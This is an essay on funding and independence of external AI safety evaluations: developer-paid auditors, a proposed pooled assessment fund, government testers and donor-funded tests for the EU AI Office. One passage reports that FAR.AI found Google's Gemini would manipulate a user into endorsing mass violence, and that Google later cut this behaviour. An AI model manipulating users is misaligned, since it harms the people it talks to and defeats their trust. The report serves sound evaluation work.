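Payment by developers will probably spread before anyone has built an alternative. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Their control standards and board reviews are due the following January. A new industry fund could hardly be ready by the December deadline, so the companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors. They will also have to choose before the standards are due, which makes it harder to know what expertise an auditor should have.

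Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells accredited AI assurance. Under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?", Desai (2026) warned in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the accord. Her firm could gain business from stricter accreditation, but the question is a good one because AI evaluators have no board like the one that oversees American accountants.

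Trump plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board approved auditors or checked a sample of their work, developers would find it harder to find a lenient auditor. The board would do much less for auditors' independence if it only read the reports that companies chose to send.

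### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

In a July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and Alejandro Tlaie of SaferAI proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Developers would jointly pay for evaluations and no longer choose the evaluator. SaferAI itself assesses developers, so it might one day apply for money from the fund.

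The plan would work as follows:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, brings the founding companies together and provides the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.
2. Each company contributes in proportion to its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The suggested rate is 0.05%, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Donors can add to the pot.
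3. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This also eases the competition-law worries that arise when rivals pool their resources.
4. The fund sets conditions for assessors, such as a record of red-teaming and strong security, and approves a range of methods.
5. The fund selects the assessors and pays them, so no developer pays its own assessor.
6. After a set period, a different assessor takes over at each company.
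7. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

The most valuable part of the plan is that developers would no longer choose their assessors. Pollution audits in Gujarat became far more accurate under rules that combined this change with pooled payment. Koivula and Tlaie also want the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work. They don't specify whether that person would come from another organisation, and a colleague might share the first person's bias.

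The fund could cover the cost. If the contributions are annual, as a comparison with companies' audit fees suggests, five developers would contribute $50 million to $250 million a year. That would support three to sixteen evaluators, each with the budget METR hopes to have in 2026. The rate is low compared with the Accenture agreement. A company would have to spend $400 billion a year on capital to owe the fund the $200 million that Anthropic expects to invest.

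However, a charge based on capital spending could favour developers that rent computing power. A developer that builds $50 billion of data centres would owe $25 million, while a rival that rents the same computing power from a cloud company might owe almost nothing. The fund would have to count rent as well, or charge by the computing power each developer uses.

### Why a voluntary pool may be fragile

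Under this plan, a developer could not stop payment to a single assessor, but it could leave the fund. If five companies contributed $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, and the largest contributor left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a third of its income. Sanctions for retaliation would also be hard to enforce, because expelling a company would save it money. The American accountants' board avoids this problem because companies must pay its fees.

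A fund also cannot guarantee evaluators access. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves both decisions to the developers. Unless contributors gave up that discretion, the fund could assign METR to assess OpenAI, and OpenAI could still limit METR to a short, shallow assessment. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, and that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power. If the fund bought that computing power from the developer under assessment, some of the developer's contribution would return to it.

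The fund would make assessors dependent on its managers instead of on developers. An assessor they rejected might have few other places to ask for money, much like a new AI safety group that Coefficient Giving turns down. Requiring a record in red-teaming would make this worse for newcomers. Two or three funds with different managers would give a rejected assessor somewhere else to apply, but would duplicate some administration.

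The AI Safety Fund is the closest existing example. It also combines money from companies and philanthropists, and a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. But it supports safety research, and the Forum's members may be happy to pay for that yet balk at paying for investigations of their own unreleased models by someone they did not choose. A separate manager also offers assessors little protection if the contributors can replace it at will.

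Koivula and Tlaie were inspired by TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Such an association loses money when it misses a fault, but the AI Assessment Fund would not. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually charge less to developers that pass credible evaluations, but accept that this would require robust liability laws.

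### Government testers

A government can employ its own testers or pay outsiders. Officials choose who does the work, and a developer cannot stop the payments, though it may be able to refuse access to its models. The American and British institutes test models with developers' voluntary cooperation.

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, favoured both methods. It recommended more federal support for independent auditing, which could include research money, prizes, computing power or help with access to models. It also wanted the government to build the capacity to run evaluations itself and to step in if independent auditors fell short. Prizes or computing power would leave an evaluator freer than a contract that specifies each test, but an evaluator could not rely on them to pay salaries.

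Staff are probably harder to find than money. NTIA cited an Anthropic comment that "red teaming talent currently resides within private AI labs". Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the American and British institutes and the EU AI Office as small teams that need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. Founders Pledge raises money to provide some of that expertise, so it has an interest in making this claim, but its account is consistent with the UK and EU decisions to pay for METR's help.

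Governments have classified information that donors and consulting firms can't provide. An official tester could compare a model's advice about weapons with this information and tell whether the advice would work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise to test for dangers in classified fields.

Government funding brings political direction. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for the government to evaluate frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Cyberattacks are a sensible priority, but testers following such an order may have little time to study manipulation or bias. Donors steer evaluators' agendas too, but an evaluator can look for a second donor, an option civil servants don't have.

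Governments also have reasons to want good evaluation results. The Straits Times reported that when Trump announced the accord, he supported a rapid expansion of data centres, and his administration had recently launched an AI tool for government use. A government that promotes the industry and relies on its products may not welcome a finding that those products are unsafe. It might be more willing to hear the same finding about a foreign model or a company it was quarrelling with.

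Budgets are also vulnerable. The American institute faced possible cuts in 2025. Founders Pledge considers the UK AI Security Institute at risk because political support has weakened under the current government. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the country's AI safety work. It reasons that defending the institute now would cost far less than rebuilding it later.

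That may be a good use of money, but it makes government funding less separate from donors than it appears. The institute has supported METR, and Founders Pledge gave METR a grant in 2024. A critic such as Bass could easily describe the campaign as one METR donor protecting another source of METR's income. A multi-year budget guaranteed by law would protect the institute better than a campaign, though a later Parliament could repeal it.

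### Donors paying for a regulator's tests

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has had binding powers over frontier developers. Its mandate covers the risk that models will manipulate people, but according to Founders Pledge, the office lacked the capacity to enforce the relevant standards. Nonprofits offered to help and needed funding before the powers took effect.

Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to develop manipulation tests for a consortium that works for the AI Office. It gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force to produce the measurements the office needed. Members of the Founders Pledge community supplied $200,000 of the combined $700,000, and its global catastrophic risks fund supplied the rest.

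FAR.AI had already tested whether models would try to persuade users to accept harmful ideas. Google's Gemini refused to endorse mass violence when asked directly, but it would manipulate a user into endorsing it. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from FAR.AI's funder. If it is accurate, an outside evaluation changed a frontier model without legal backing, which weakens the ControlAI adviser's case against evaluations.

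According to Founders Pledge, Google is also the only major developer whose published safety framework tracks manipulation as a capability. Other major developers would have had little reason to commission these tests. Without donors, the AI Office might have begun enforcing its rules with no good way to test whether a model broke them.

The European Union could easily have paid this sum, so the obstacle was probably time. A donor can decide in days, while public bodies can take many months to award a contract. A temporary gift makes sense for that reason, but tests go out of date as models change. Apart's task force was due to last six months, and the AI Office will have to enforce the law for as long as it applies. If Founders Pledge loses interest, the office will need to find the money or let the tests lapse.

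Such gifts also give donors some influence over which rules a regulator can enforce. Donors did not add manipulation to the AI Office's mandate, but if a mandate covers ten risks and donors pay for good tests of three, the regulator will find it easiest to act on those three. Donors have less influence when they fund something more neutral. Founders Pledge gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard. The coalition has built a standard format for recording evaluation results, which the US institute has adopted. The format helps people compare scores but does not determine which dangers anyone tests for.

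A developer facing a penalty under the AI Act would have good reason to ask who paid for the test behind it and whether the donors owned shares in a rival. The AI Office could require the outside evaluators that help it to disclose their donors and those donors' holdings in AI companies. It could also have its own staff repeat any decisive test before it imposes a penalty. The Office already pays METR for advice, and it could pay for the next round of manipulation tests in the same way.
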